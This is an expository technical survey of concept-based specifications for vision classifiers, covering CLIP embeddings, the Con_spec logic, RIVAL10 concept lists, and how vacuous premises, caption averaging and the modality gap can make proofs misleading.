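# Concept-based specifications for vision classifiers in CLIP's embedding space

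## Background: classifiers, CLIP and what it means to verify a property

A concept-based specification is an exact statement about an image classifier that refers to things people can name in a picture, such as wheels, ears or stop signs. An engineer can start with a requirement in ordinary words, such as "the classifier never labels a stop sign as a speed limit", and try to prove it for a whole set of images, whereas a test could only sample a few. But a classifier receives an image as a list of pixel values, and nobody has a formula over those values that picks out the stop signs. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) proposed taking the meaning of the words from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images with captions, in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*.

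### Stop signs and pixels

People who verify neural networks usually write a requirement as a condition P on the input and a condition Q on the output. For every input x, if P(x) is true, then Q must be true of the network's output. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the standard form. The requirement is a formal specification when P and Q are formulas that are either true or false for every input.

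In the stop-sign sentence, Q is easy to formalise because it only requires that "speed limit" does not get the highest score. P is hard because a formula for "x shows a stop sign" would have to describe, in terms of pixels, every position, shape, angle and colour in which a stop sign can appear. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) point out in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who could write that formula could use it as the detector and would not need machine learning.

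The trouble is specific to inputs like images, where a single pixel value means almost nothing. ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, is a network that takes five measurements of two aircraft (their distance, angles and speeds) and picks one of five steering advisories. Each measurement means something by itself, so the engineers could write "if the intruder is straight ahead and closing in, do not advise clear of conflict" as a few intervals on those five numbers.

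One condition on images does translate into pixels without loss, namely that no pixel changes by more than a small amount. Take a known image x₀ and a small number ε. The condition P is then a list of inequalities, two for each pixel value:

x₀,ᵢ − ε ≤ xᵢ ≤ x₀,ᵢ + ε

and Q requires the classifier to give x the same label as x₀. This is local robustness, or pixel-level robustness. It matters in its own right, since changes too small for a person to notice can flip a classifier's label (an image altered in this way is an adversarial example). It is also by far the most convenient thing to write down, and the field has mostly followed the convenience. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) calls it the most widely studied property. The field's annual competition, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International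 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, has large vision benchmarks of exactly this kind. One asks about changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values of an image. Another lets every pixel value move by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record.

A proof of local robustness covers infinitely many inputs, but they all look like one photograph. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) found that even on MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits, neighbourhoods around the training images covered 0% of the test images. A new "1" can lie further from the nearest training image than an adversarial example does, so any neighbourhood small enough to pass verification is too small to contain the new digit. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that a network only needs to behave well on inputs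 it will actually meet, but those inputs usually have no precise mathematical definition, so verification usually relies on small regions around known data points instead.

Before CLIP, researchers had already tried to supply the missing half of the specification with learned components. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, trained an add-on near the output of a driving network to recognise the relevant input property. Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify*, trained a generator that turns a car's distance and angle to a lane marking into a 16 × 16 picture. They then asked whether a second network's distance estimate stays within 0.25 of the truth for every distance and angle in a given range. Xie and colleagues trained a separate network to detect the sign, so that the requirement becomes "if the detector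 fires, the driving network brakes". Each method makes the requirement provable, but the proof depends on the quality of a learned component, and each new property needs a new component. CLIP is attractive because one existing model covers a very large vocabulary.

### Encoder, head and cosine similarity

A classifier is a function that takes an image and returns a score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. The function can be split into an encoder, which turns the image into a feature vector (a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers), and a head, which turns that vector into the class scores. An embedding is the vector a model computes for an image or a text.

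The classifier that Mangal and colleagues study is a ResNet18, a fairly small convolutional network. Its embedding has 512 numbers and its head is a single linear layer, so each of the ten class scores is a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant. Nearly all the complexity is in the encoder, and the head is simple enough to write out as ten linear equations.

To compare two embeddings, most of the work in this area uses cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

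cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Take a = (1, 2, 2) and b = (2, 1, 2). Both have length √9 = 3, and multiplying entry by entry gives 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, so the similarity is 8/9, or about 0.89. Now take c = (2, −2, 1), which also has length 3. Against a, the products are 2 − 4 + 2 = 0, so the similarity is 0 and the vectors stand at right angles. The scale runs from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). Doubling a to (2, 4, 4) changes none of these results, because the length cancels. Cosine similarity compares directions only, and that small fact later makes some of the proofs much cheaper.

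### How CLIP connects pictures with captions

CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, that produce vectors in the same space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-caption pairs collected from the internet. For each batch of N pairs, the encoders embed the images and captions, and the cosine similarities between every image and every caption form an N × N table. N of the entries belong to true pairs, and the other N² − N pair an image with another image's caption. The training step adjusts both encoders to raise the similarities of true pairs and lower the rest. The batches had 32,768 pairs, so each table had more than a billion entries.

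CLIP is trained to match whole captions to images. Its training data has no labels for where the wheels are or whether a truck has any. Anything CLIP's space encodes about wheels is a by-product of captions that mention them, so the quality of that encoding should be measured for each concept.

A trained CLIP model can classify images into classes it was never given labels for, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes one caption per class, such as "A photo of a truck." and "A photo of a frog.", and embeds the captions with the text encoder. The image encoder then embeds a new image, and the predicted class is the one whose caption embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image embedding. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, this reached 76.2% accuracy. That matches the original ResNet-50, a network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million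 labelled examples. Accuracy also depends on how the captions are worded, and averaging the embeddings of 80 differently phrased captions per class added 3.5 percentage points over a single phrasing.

In the terms of the previous subsection, the text encoder's caption embeddings are the weights of a linear head, with one row per class. CLIP therefore splits into an image encoder and a head like any other classifier, and the same proof methods apply to it.

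Radford and colleagues list German traffic signs among the tasks on which zero-shot CLIP is weak, although people without special training recognise such signs reliably. This is a reason to treat the sentence about stop signs and speed limits as an illustration rather than an established result. An ordinary classifier also has its own embedding space, which does not include captions. Connecting that space to CLIP's takes a learned map, which Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues introduced in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (2023).

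### Verifiers, counterexamples and linear programs

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and tries to determine whether the specification holds for every input it covers. In practice, it looks for a counterexample, an input that satisfies P and violates Q. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) defines a verifier by its three possible results: the property holds, a counterexample is found, or the attempt is inconclusive.

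Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claimed proof is only as reliable as the verifier that produced it. A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved holds. The rules that Kaulen and colleagues report for the 2025 competition reflect this concern. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, an inconclusive run earned none, and a wrong answer lost 150. When two tools disagreed, the one claiming a violation had to produce a working counterexample. One entrant, SobolBox, tested a carefully chosen sample of inputs and reported "no violation" when it found none, an answer its developer labelled high-confidence but unsound. A proof can also fail to hold for the deployed network because the verifier may assume exact real numbers while the network computes with rounded ones.

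If a sound verifier proves a formula, the formula is true, but it may fit the original sentence badly. Suppose the verifier proves "if the detector fires, the car brakes". When the detector misses a faded stop sign, the "if" half is false, so the formula is true of that image whatever the car does. Mangal and colleagues likewise say that their own proofs are sound only relative to the numbers that stand in for the concepts.

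How can a computer check infinitely many inputs at all? The simplest case, and the one that most of the CLIP-based proofs reduce to, is a linear program. This is the problem of finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities, usually while making some linear quantity as large as possible. A toy head shows the mechanism. Let the feature vector have two entries, w₁ and w₂, and let the head compute

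- stop-sign score = 2w₁ + w₂
- speed-limit score = w₁ + 2w₂

The claim is that "stop sign" outscores "speed limit" for every feature vector with w₁ between 0.6 and 1 and w₂ between 0 and 0.5. A counterexample would be a vector in that box with a speed-limit score at least as high as its stop-sign score. Subtracting one score from the other reduces this condition to w₂ ≥ w₁. But w₁ is at least 0.6 and w₂ is at most 0.5, so no counterexample exists. This proves the claim for the whole box without testing vectors one by one.

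If we widen the box so that w₂ can reach 0.8, the same program has a solution, for example w₁ = 0.6 and w₂ = 0.8, where the scores are 2.0 and 2.2. This solution is a counterexample. A solver can also maximise the gap between the scores, which shows that the worst failure in the box is 0.2.

The same argument works for any number of features. By Farkas's lemma, whenever a system of linear inequalities has no solution, some combination of them adds up to a contradiction such as 0.5 ≥ 0.6. The solver can find that combination, which serves as the proof. With 512 features the arithmetic is longer, but a computer can still do it quickly.

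Verifying a whole network is harder because it has non-linear steps between its linear layers, most commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each ReLU either passes its number through or blocks it. Once those states are fixed, the network is linear again, but n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. Verifiers therefore split the problem into cases and use quickly computed bounds to discard whole groups of them, a strategy called branch and bound. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 competition, works this way. Even so, the vision transformers in that competition were cut down to two or three layers so that verifiers could handle them. Verifying the head alone is easier, but the counterexample in the toy problem is a pair of numbers, and there may be no photograph that produces it. Xie and colleagues complain of the same problem in ordinary verification, where counterexamples to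 properties that cover all inputs are often unlike any real image and so of little use.

### The RIVAL10 images

Most experiments on concept-based specifications use RIVAL10, a dataset that Moayeri, Pope and colleagues published in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022). It holds about 26,000 photographs from ImageNet, roughly 21,000 for training and 5,000 for testing. The researchers merged 20 ImageNet classes in pairs to get ten: bird, car, cat, deer, dog, equine, frog, plane, ship and truck. The published properties therefore concern things like trucks and their wheels.

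The dataset is useful here because every image also has yes-or-no labels for 18 attributes. Eleven are for things found on the object: wheels, wings, text, a tail, a mane, horns, a beak, a long snout, coloured eyes, ears and, separately, floppy ears. The other seven describe its look or shape: metallic, hairy, wet, patterned, rectangular, tall and long. The attributes predict the class well. A linear classifier given only these 18 labels, without any pixels, picks the right class for 93.3% of the test images.

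Paid crowd workers who had passed a qualification test supplied the labels. Moayeri and colleagues monitored them by mixing in images with known answers. On those images, the workers' precision averaged 0.81 and their recall 0.84, so about one in five of their "present" marks was wrong and they missed about one in six attributes that were there. A second round, in which workers outlined each marked attribute, made it possible to remove false marks, but it covered only attributes already marked, so it presumably didn't recover the missed ones.

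In the study by Mangal and colleagues, the ResNet18 classifies 96.73% of the test images from the ten classes correctly, and CLIP, with one caption per class, classifies 98.79% correctly. The ResNet18 figure may be inflated because the model's encoder was trained on the full ImageNet collection, which, as Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge, overlaps with RIVAL10's test images.

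## Writing a property with concepts: strength predicates and the Con_spec language

Con_spec is the small logical language in which Mangal and colleagues write concept-based specifications. It has two kinds of basic statement. The statement predict(x, c) is true when the classifier gives image x the class c. The strength predicate >(x, con₁, con₂) is true when the concept con₁ has a higher reading on x than con₂. An engineer can combine these using only "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨). "If A then B", or A ⟹ B, is shorthand for ¬A ∨ B, so it is false only when A is true and B is false. In practice people drop the x and write statements such as predict(truck) and wheels > ears.

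### What makes a formula true

A formula has no truth value until someone supplies a classifier f, an input v and a function called rep, which produces the concept readings. For each concept name, rep returns a rule that turns an image into a number. Given all three, wheels > ears is true if

rep(wheels)(v) > rep(ears)(v)

and predict(truck) is true if "truck" alone has the highest score in f(v). The connectives work as they do in any logic.

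Con_spec leaves the choice of rep open. Mangal and colleagues use similarities in CLIP's space, but they allow any function that returns numbers, including a separate neural network for each concept. Two engineers can therefore prove the same formula about the same classifier but establish different properties, for example if one computes rep directly from CLIP's image encoder and the other computes it from the classifier's features through the learned map.

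A specification also needs an input scope B, the set of inputs it covers. Definition 1 of the paper puts the pieces together:

(f, rep, B) ⊨ e if e is true of f, x and rep for every x in B

where ⊨ reads "satisfies". If B is the set of 5,000 RIVAL10 test images, a computer can evaluate the formula on each one, and the result is an ordinary test. If B is a region with infinitely many inputs, the claim needs a proof. B can even be every possible input, but Mangal and colleagues found that too demanding, since most arrays of pixel values show nothing recognisable. A formula that holds over B also holds over every part of B, down to the empty set, where every formula holds. A report that a classifier "satisfies" a formula therefore means little unless it names both rep and B.

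This scheme can express local robustness without any concepts. Let B be the box of images that differ from a known image x₀ by small pixel changes, and let the formula be predict(c), where c is the label of x₀.

Strength predicates depend only on the order of the readings. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025) reuses these predicates for all 18 × 18 = 324 pairs of RIVAL10 concepts. Eighteen of the predicates compare a concept with itself, so they are always false. The other 306 form opposite pairs, such as wheels > ears and ears > wheels, and at most one of each pair can be true. The 324 answers for an image are therefore equivalent to one ranking of the 18 concepts from strongest to weakest. Adding 0.1 to every reading would change none of the answers, and no Con_spec formula can express "the wheels reading is above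 0.25".

### The stop-sign rule and the two directions of implication

The sentence about stop signs now has a direct translation. Class names can serve as concepts too, so the list of concepts can include "stop sign" and "speed-limit sign":

stop sign > speed-limit sign ⟹ ¬predict(speed limit)

The formula forbids the classifier from answering "speed limit" whenever an image reads more strongly as a stop sign than as a speed-limit sign. Like the rule built on a stop-sign detector, it does not cover a faded stop sign that fails this comparison. If a real speed-limit sign reads more strongly as a stop sign, the formula forbids the correct answer, and a verifier will report a correct classification as a counterexample.

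This is a safety rule, with a concept in the premise and a restriction on the prediction in the conclusion. Mangal and colleagues give a similar rule for images that contain ears, which the classifier should never label as trucks. But the specifications whose results they report run from prediction to concept, for example

predict(truck) ⟹ wheels > ears

They compare such formulas to formal explanations. If a model predicts "truck" for the right reasons, wheels should be more strongly present than ears in its representation of the image.

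In a safety rule, the concept reading determines which images the rule covers. That reading is uncertain, and a bad one can exclude an image that matters without anyone noticing. In a right-reasons check, coverage depends instead on the classifier's own output, which a computer can evaluate exactly. An engineer who wants to keep a car from driving past stop signs needs the safety rule, while the right-reasons check is better suited to deciding which predictions to trust.

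Logically, though, the directions are closer than they look. "If A then B" is equivalent to "if not B then not A", so the check on trucks is the same formula as

¬(wheels > ears) ⟹ ¬predict(truck)

which forbids "truck" whenever ears read at least as high as wheels. It is a safety rule with an odd premise.

"For the right reasons" also overstates what the formula checks. The formula requires a prediction and an ordering of readings to occur together, but it doesn't require the classifier to use the wheels. A classifier that predicts "truck" for anything on a road would pass the check without using the wheels if every road image in the scope showed wheels and no ears, and the readings reflected this. To find out what a prediction depends on, one has to change something and see whether the prediction changes. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) do this in *Concept-Based Abductive and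 Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* by erasing concepts from the feature vector and running the head again.

### When an image "has" a concept

Most requirements in ordinary words mention one concept at a time, as in "the image contains ears", whereas a strength predicate needs two. Mangal and colleagues bridge the gap with a defined predicate:

hasCon(con) = (con > con₁) ∧ (con > con₂) ∧ …

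with one comparison for every other concept on the list. An image has ears if ears beats everything else.

The paper illustrates the definition with a classifier for cats, dogs, birds, cars and trucks, and with a list of three concepts: metallic, ears and wheels. Its example specification is

hasCon(metallic) ∧ hasCon(wheels) ∧ ¬hasCon(ears) ⟹ predict(truck) ∨ predict(car)

The specification is meant to require that a metallic thing with wheels and no ears be classified as a truck or a car, but its premise is false for every image, whatever rep may be. hasCon(metallic) requires metallic > wheels, and hasCon(wheels) requires wheels > metallic, which cannot both hold. The implication is therefore vacuously true of every classifier, including one that labels every truck a cat. A verifier would report the specification as proved, and would do the same if the conclusion were predict(cat).

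With an unrestricted list, hasCon holds only for the single top-ranked concept, so no two concepts can be present together. Unless there is a tie for first place, one concept is always present. For example, if the list is metallic, ears and wheels, hasCon holds for exactly one of them in a photograph of a bare wall, barring a tie.

Mangal and colleagues offer a remedy in one sentence: in practice, they restrict the list to concepts that are irrelevant to x. For trucks and cars, metallic and wheels are relevant and ears is not. Comparing only with ears, hasCon(metallic) shrinks to metallic > ears, and hasCon(wheels) shrinks to wheels > ears. Both can now be true of the same image. Even here the list needs care. If it contains nothing but ears, then hasCon(ears) has no rival left to compare with, and a conjunction of no statements counts as true. Every image then has ears, ¬hasCon(ears) is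 always false, and the specification is vacuous again. The engineer has to give ears a list of its own, with metallic and wheels on it. With that list, ¬hasCon(ears) follows from the other two conditions, and the specification becomes

(metallic > ears) ∧ (wheels > ears) ⟹ predict(truck) ∨ predict(car)

This is a real claim, but it may not be the right one. A photograph of a bird shows no metal, wheels or visible ears, so all three readings should be low. If the reading for ears happens to be the lowest, the premise is true and the formula requires the classifier to classify the bird as a truck or a car. Adding beak to the list of irrelevant concepts would probably fix this, because wheels > beak should be false for a bird. But the engineer would then have changed the meaning of "has wheels" by adding a concept unrelated to wheels.

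For RIVAL10, Mangal and colleagues make the lists from the dataset's attribute labels. A concept is relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images have that label. Each pairing of a relevant concept with an irrelevant one gives a strength predicate that should hold for the class. Hu and colleagues print the resulting lists, which give 522 pairs in total, matching the number of predicates in the original study.

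| Class | Relevant concepts | Relevant × irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| truck | wheels, text, metallic, rectangular, long, tall | 6 × 12 = 72 |
| car | wheels, metallic, rectangular | 3 × 15 = 45 |
| plane | wings, metallic, long, tall | 4 × 14 = 56 |
| ship | metallic, rectangular, wet, long, tall | 5 × 13 = 65 |
| cat | ears, coloured eyes, hairy | 3 × 15 = 45 |
| dog | long snout, floppy ears, ears, hairy | 4 × 14 = 56 |
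| equine | long snout, ears, tail, mane, hairy | 5 × 13 = 65 |
| deer | long snout, horns, ears, hairy | 4 × 14 = 56 |
| frog | wet | 1 × 17 = 17 |
| bird | wings, beak, patterned | 3 × 15 = 45 |

Under the truck list, an image counts as having wheels if *wheels* is stronger than twelve other concepts, mostly animal parts. Under the car list, *wheels* must also be stronger than *text*, *long* and *tall*. A photograph of a long lorry covered in lettering could therefore count as having wheels under the truck list but not under the car list.

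"Irrelevant" is also used loosely here. Tail is not on the cat list, so ears > tail is one of the predicates that should hold for every cat, yet up to 70% of the cat photographs could have a tail label. A pattern typical of the class is being applied to each image.

Safety rules pose a deeper problem because the concepts that are irrelevant to x depend on what x shows, which is what the classifier is supposed to determine. In a right-reasons check, the formula specifies a class, so the engineer can use that class's list. In a rule such as "an image with ears is never a truck", the premise doesn't specify the class. The engineer has to choose one list for all images, then check that the premise is true of some real photographs and false of others. This check takes almost no effort and would have caught the vacuous example.

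A proved right-reasons check sometimes implies a safety rule. Suppose a verifier has proved predict(truck) ⟹ wheels > ears over some scope, and wheels is on the list for ears. If an image in that scope has ears, then ears > wheels. So wheels > ears is false, and the classifier cannot have predicted "truck". The rule hasCon(ears) ⟹ ¬predict(truck) therefore holds over the same scope without a separate proof.

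### Comparison and presence

The statement wheels > ears means that an image matches wheels more strongly than ears, but it may match both poorly. A ship, for example, usually has neither, yet if its readings were 0.19 for wheels and 0.18 for ears (invented numbers), wheels > ears would be true. Unless the two readings are exactly equal, every image satisfies either wheels > ears or ears > wheels, whether it contains both things, one of them, or neither.

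This limits what a right-reasons check can catch. A ship that the classifier mistakes for a truck satisfies wheels > ears whenever wheels scores even slightly higher than ears. A truck predicate can be expected to expose this mistake only if it compares a concept that trucks have and ships lack with one that ships have and trucks lack. According to the class lists, only two of the 72 truck predicates do this, wheels > wet and text > wet. For a dog mistaken for a truck, 24 predicates make the equivalent comparison. For a car, none do, because every concept on the car list is also on the truck list, so a classifier that confused cars with trucks could satisfy all 72 predicates.

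This looseness comes from the graded readings, for which no value means "absent", and not from the grammar. If rep instead returned the RIVAL10 workers' labels, 1 for present and 0 for absent, wheels > ears would be true only if wheels were present and ears absent, as a reader would expect. But labels exist only for images that someone has labelled, so the scope could then never be larger than a finite collection of images.

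Canizales and colleagues give the readings a zero point. They subtract an average from the image embeddings and another from the concept directions, and then treat a concept as positive or negative according to the sign of its own reading. One of their explanations for images classified as ships is simply "harbour, positive", with no second concept in sight. The zero has a definite meaning. If z is an image embedding, μ the average image embedding and c the centred concept direction, the reading is positive exactly when

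(z − μ) · c > 0, that is, z · c > μ · c

where the dot stands for multiplying entry by entry and adding up. "Positive for wheels" thus means "more wheel-like than the average image". In a collection made up entirely of trucks, the differences from the average add up to zero, so unless all the trucks score the same, some of them must come out negative for wheels. The dependence on a list of rival concepts has become a dependence on a collection of images.

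Mangal and colleagues also mention that the logic could be moved into the concept itself. A single concept "wheels and metallic", with captions that mention both, would avoid the contradiction between two hasCon statements. They leave this to future work, and it would depend on CLIP's text encoder interpreting "and" correctly.

### Other ways to give concept names a meaning

Because rep is a free parameter, it doesn't have to use CLIP. Using CLIP requires little labeling, though, because the engineer writes a set of captions for each concept and fits the learned map on images that need no concept labels. Mangal and colleagues report that solving takes at most a few seconds per specification, since the solver handles only the classifier's head, a linear map and a comparison of readings.

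Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, obtain concept directions from example images. To define "striped", they collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, run both through the vision classifier and record the activations at a chosen layer. They then train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary represents the concept. Even random photographs would produce a direction, so they typically repeat the training 500 times with different random sets and reject a concept if its effect on the class is inconsistent. They can also train on examples of one concept against examples of another, and the resulting direction is very nearly a strength predicate because it measures which of the two concepts an image is closer to.

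Some of Kim and colleagues' experiments used only 30 images per concept, collected with a search engine. At that rate the 18 RIVAL10 concepts would need 540 images, so CLIP does not save much labelling for a short, fixed vocabulary. The saving grows with the vocabulary and with the number of classifiers, since each classifier needs its own directions. But these directions lie in the classifier's own feature space, so they need no map to CLIP. Kim and colleagues measure how sensitive predictions are to concepts and do not attempt proofs, but if the directions came from the layer that feeds a linear head, a solver could handle a comparison of two directions as easily as one in CLIP's space. Example images also have biases. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a direction learned from images of CEOs, the top three were pinstripes.

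Cheng and colleagues, whose add-on recognises an input property from a driving network's late layers, also confine the solver to the end of the network. They need labelled images for every property, and their method assumes that the add-on classifies all of its training images correctly. For a network developed by Audi, they proved under certain conditions that it never outputs steering far left when the road bends right, but they could not prove that it never outputs going straight. For another property, traffic in the adjacent lanes, the add-on did little better than chance. They attribute this to late layers, which tend to drop information that the output does not need. This matters for mapped readings too, because they also come from late features, and no map can restore a concept that the encoder has discarded. Cheng and colleagues also show that if γ is the probability that an image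 has the property and the recogniser misses it, a proof supports the claim with probability at most 1 − γ.

The specification networks of Xie and colleagues take the pixels directly as input. Their language, NESAL, lets a formula combine the outputs of several networks on several inputs. It can therefore express fairness, which requires comparing two inputs that differ only in a sensitive feature such as sex. Con_spec cannot, because it evaluates each formula on one input at a time. A NESAL formula can also specify its own input scope. An autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, reproduces unfamiliar inputs badly, so the formula can exempt any image that the autoencoder fails to reproduce closely. On handwritten digits, the counterexamples that Xie and colleagues show with this condition look far more like digits than those without it.

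These advantages require a lot of data and computation. Each concept's network should preferably be trained on different data from the classifier, so that the two do not share mistakes. Xie and colleagues used 60,000 training images of digits and 39,209 of German traffic signs. The solver must then reason about both networks, starting from the pixels. To keep this feasible, they shrank the traffic signs to 16 × 16 pixels and used classifiers with three hidden layers of 12 neurons for the property closest to the stop-sign rule. This property requires the classifier to output class c whenever the recogniser detects c. With a limit of 1,800 seconds per problem, the solver proved the property every time for the traffic signs, but for the digits it found counterexamples in every case except one that timed out. Xie and colleagues suspect that the low resolution explains the success on traffic signs.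 The solver would also prove the property if the recogniser never detected anything, because the property would then hold vacuously, as in the hasCon example.

They also suggest that public repositories or regulators could supply ready-made specification networks. CLIP nearly fills that role, but it is far too large for a solver to analyze in this way, so Mangal and colleagues need the learned map.

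Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2023), in *Deeper Notions of Correctness in Image-Based DNNs*, attach words to regions of a photograph. A pretrained segmentation model outlines an entity such as a face or hair, and the property lets only that region vary. For "gender is independent of skin colour", a small network placed in front of the classifier recolours the face within a range of natural skin tones, and the classifier's answer must stay the same. The approach needs no new labels if a segmentation model already covers the entity, and one of the two models they used recognises more than 1,200 types. They estimate that outlining the entities in their 8,417 images by hand would take about 500 person-days at 5,400 seconds per image, which assumes 24-hour working days. Their software generated the properties in under 30 minutes.

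Each of these properties starts from one existing photograph, so it cannot cover "all images of stop signs" as a concept premise is meant to. Toledo and colleagues also used attack algorithms to search for counterexamples and did not attempt proofs. They found violations for 437 images when varying the face colour and 502 when varying the hair colour, about 5% and 6% of the total. If a face is badly outlined, such a search produces a false alarm, which a person can spot by looking at the picture, whereas a proof, as they point out, would give a false guarantee.

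## Concept directions from CLIP's text encoder, and where they depart from meaning

A CLIP-based specification represents the word "wheels" as a single vector of 512 numbers, called the concept direction for wheels. The solver uses only this vector, so what it proves about "wheels" holds for whatever the vector measures, which can differ from wheels in ways a reader of the formula would not guess.

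### From captions to a direction

Mangal and colleagues take their recipe from Moayeri and colleagues. They write K captions that mention the concept, run each through CLIP's text encoder and average the resulting embeddings t₁, …, t_K:

c = (t₁ + … + t_K) / K

The direct concept reading for an image x is cos(z, c), where z is the CLIP image encoder's embedding of x. A mapped concept reading uses the same c but replaces z with a vector computed from the classifier's features.

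The captions come from 69 templates, each with a gap for the concept's name. Some describe the quality of the picture ("a blurry photo of a …"), some describe the object ("a photo of a dirty …"), and 14 are about drawings, paintings and other artwork. Averaging the captions' embeddings should mostly cancel details like blur and dirt, which only a few captions mention, and keep what all the captions share.

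The templates suit nouns better than adjectives. If the concept name is inserted unchanged, as the paper's appendix describes, "metallic" produces captions such as "a photo of a metallic." Only the six templates that end in "object" give a normal phrase. Seven of the 18 RIVAL10 concepts are adjectives like this. This may do little harm, but CLIP's accuracy is known to depend on wording, so the effect would be worth checking.

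Averaging also has a side effect on comparisons. Suppose every caption embedding has length 1. The average c is then shorter than 1, and the more the captions disagree, the shorter it gets. Since cosine similarity divides by the length of c, the reading works out as

cos(z, c) = (average similarity between z and the captions) / ‖c‖

Suppose an image has an average similarity of 0.20 to both the captions for wheels and the captions for text. If the averaged vectors have lengths 0.95 for wheels and 0.85 for text (invented numbers), the readings are 0.21 for wheels and 0.24 for text. The reading for text is higher only because its captions are more scattered.

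### What the test on RIVAL10 measures

This recipe doesn't guarantee that the reading for wheels goes up when an image contains wheels, so Mangal and colleagues test whether it does. For each of the 522 strength predicates from the class lists, they measure the satisfaction probability, the share of the class's test images on which the predicate holds. With about 500 test images per class, chance alone can move a rate near 95% by about a percentage point.

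For direct readings on trucks, the rates are consistently high except for predicates that involve *text*. Mangal and colleagues report similar results for cars and the other classes, and take this as strong evidence that CLIP's readings are of high quality. They show the rates only as heat maps, but the selection of predicates for their proofs gives some idea of the spread, since they keep only those that hold on more than 95% of the training images. Their charts for proofs about CLIP itself cover 37 of the 72 truck predicates and 32 of the 45 car predicates. If this filter removed all the others, 35 truck predicates and 13 car predicates did not exceed 95%, and predicates involving *text* account for at most 12 of the 35.

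Predicates that each hold on 95% of trucks may hold together on far fewer. The truck list's condition for having wheels consists of twelve comparisons. If each comparison holds on 95% of trucks, the combined condition could hold on anywhere from 40% of trucks, if the comparisons all fail on different images, to 95%, if they all fail on the same ones.

A bigger problem is that the test checks what is typical of a class, so a reading could get a nearly perfect score with no information about an image beyond its class. Suppose a reading guesses the image's class and then returns, for each concept, the share of that class's training images labeled with the concept. Every truck would get the same high number for wheels, even one photographed from an angle that hides them. This reading would satisfy all the predicates for an image whenever the class guess is right, and CLIP's guess is almost always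 right on the test images.

CLIP's readings are presumably not that crude. But CLIP learned from whole captions, and people who photograph trucks rarely mention the wheels, so some leakage from "truck" into "wheels" would be no surprise. If the leakage is strong, the right-reasons check

predict(truck) ⟹ wheels > ears

loses most of its point. It would mainly check whether CLIP's classification agrees with the classifier's, and this is something an engineer could find out without any concepts.

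An accurate reading can also fail the test. Mangal and colleagues expect an ideal reading to satisfy every sensible predicate on every image of the class. Yet up to 30% of the truck images may have no label for text, and an accurate reading for *text* should be low on a truck without lettering. The satisfaction rates can't show whether the poor results for *text* come from a bad direction, from trucks without lettering, or from both.

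A sharper test would use RIVAL10's labels to compare the reading for *text* on trucks labelled as having text with the reading on trucks without that label. Because the class is the same, any difference would have to come from something else in the image. The result would still depend on the human labels, which contain errors. The original test has the advantage of needing no labelled images once an expert has supplied the predicates, which matters for applications that have no dataset like RIVAL10.

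Mangal and colleagues say they would not attempt to verify a concept that CLIP represents badly. That rule is sensible, but applying it requires a test that can distinguish badly represented concepts from well represented ones within a class.

### A component that all images share

CLIP's image embeddings lie in one cone of the space and its text embeddings in another, according to Canizales and colleagues, who cite 2022 work by Liang and colleagues. This separation, called the modality gap, exists even though CLIP's training pulls matching images and captions together. Vectors in the same cone share a component, which can determine the result of a comparison regardless of the image's content.

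To see how, let w and e be the concept directions for wheels and ears. The length of z cancels when the two readings are compared, so wheels > ears is true exactly when

z · D > 0, where D = w/‖w‖ − e/‖e‖

Now let μ be the average image embedding and write z = μ + r, where r is what distinguishes this image from the average. Then

z · D = μ · D + r · D

The first term is the same for every image. If it is positive and larger than the most that r · D can subtract, wheels > ears holds for every image.

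In a toy space with three dimensions, suppose every image has the value 4 in the first dimension. A picture of wheels is (4, 1, 0) and a picture of ears is (4, 0, 1). The concept directions, both of length 1, are (0.6, 0.8, 0) for wheels and (0.28, 0, 0.96) for ears, so their difference is D = (0.32, 0.8, −0.96). For the picture of wheels, z · D = 1.28 + 0.8 = 2.08, which is correctly positive. For the picture of ears, z · D = 1.28 − 0.96 = 0.32, which is also positive. The picture of ears therefore scores as more wheel-like than ear-like, because the wheels direction has a larger component in the dimension that all images share.

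This happens because part of the shared component shifts one concept's reading more than another's. A gap between images and captions isn't enough to cause it. If the shared component lowered all readings equally, μ · D would be zero and every ranking would stay the same.

The test on RIVAL10 would expose the problem in extreme cases. If wheels > ears held for every image, then ears > wheels, a predicate for cats, would fail on every cat. But some pairs appear in only one order. Metallic > wheels is a predicate for planes and ships, while wheels > metallic is not a predicate for any class, because the two classes with wheels on their lists, trucks and cars, also have metallic. The test would therefore miss a constant that always put metallic above wheels. A smaller constant, which changes the order only in close cases, would be hard to notice for any pair.

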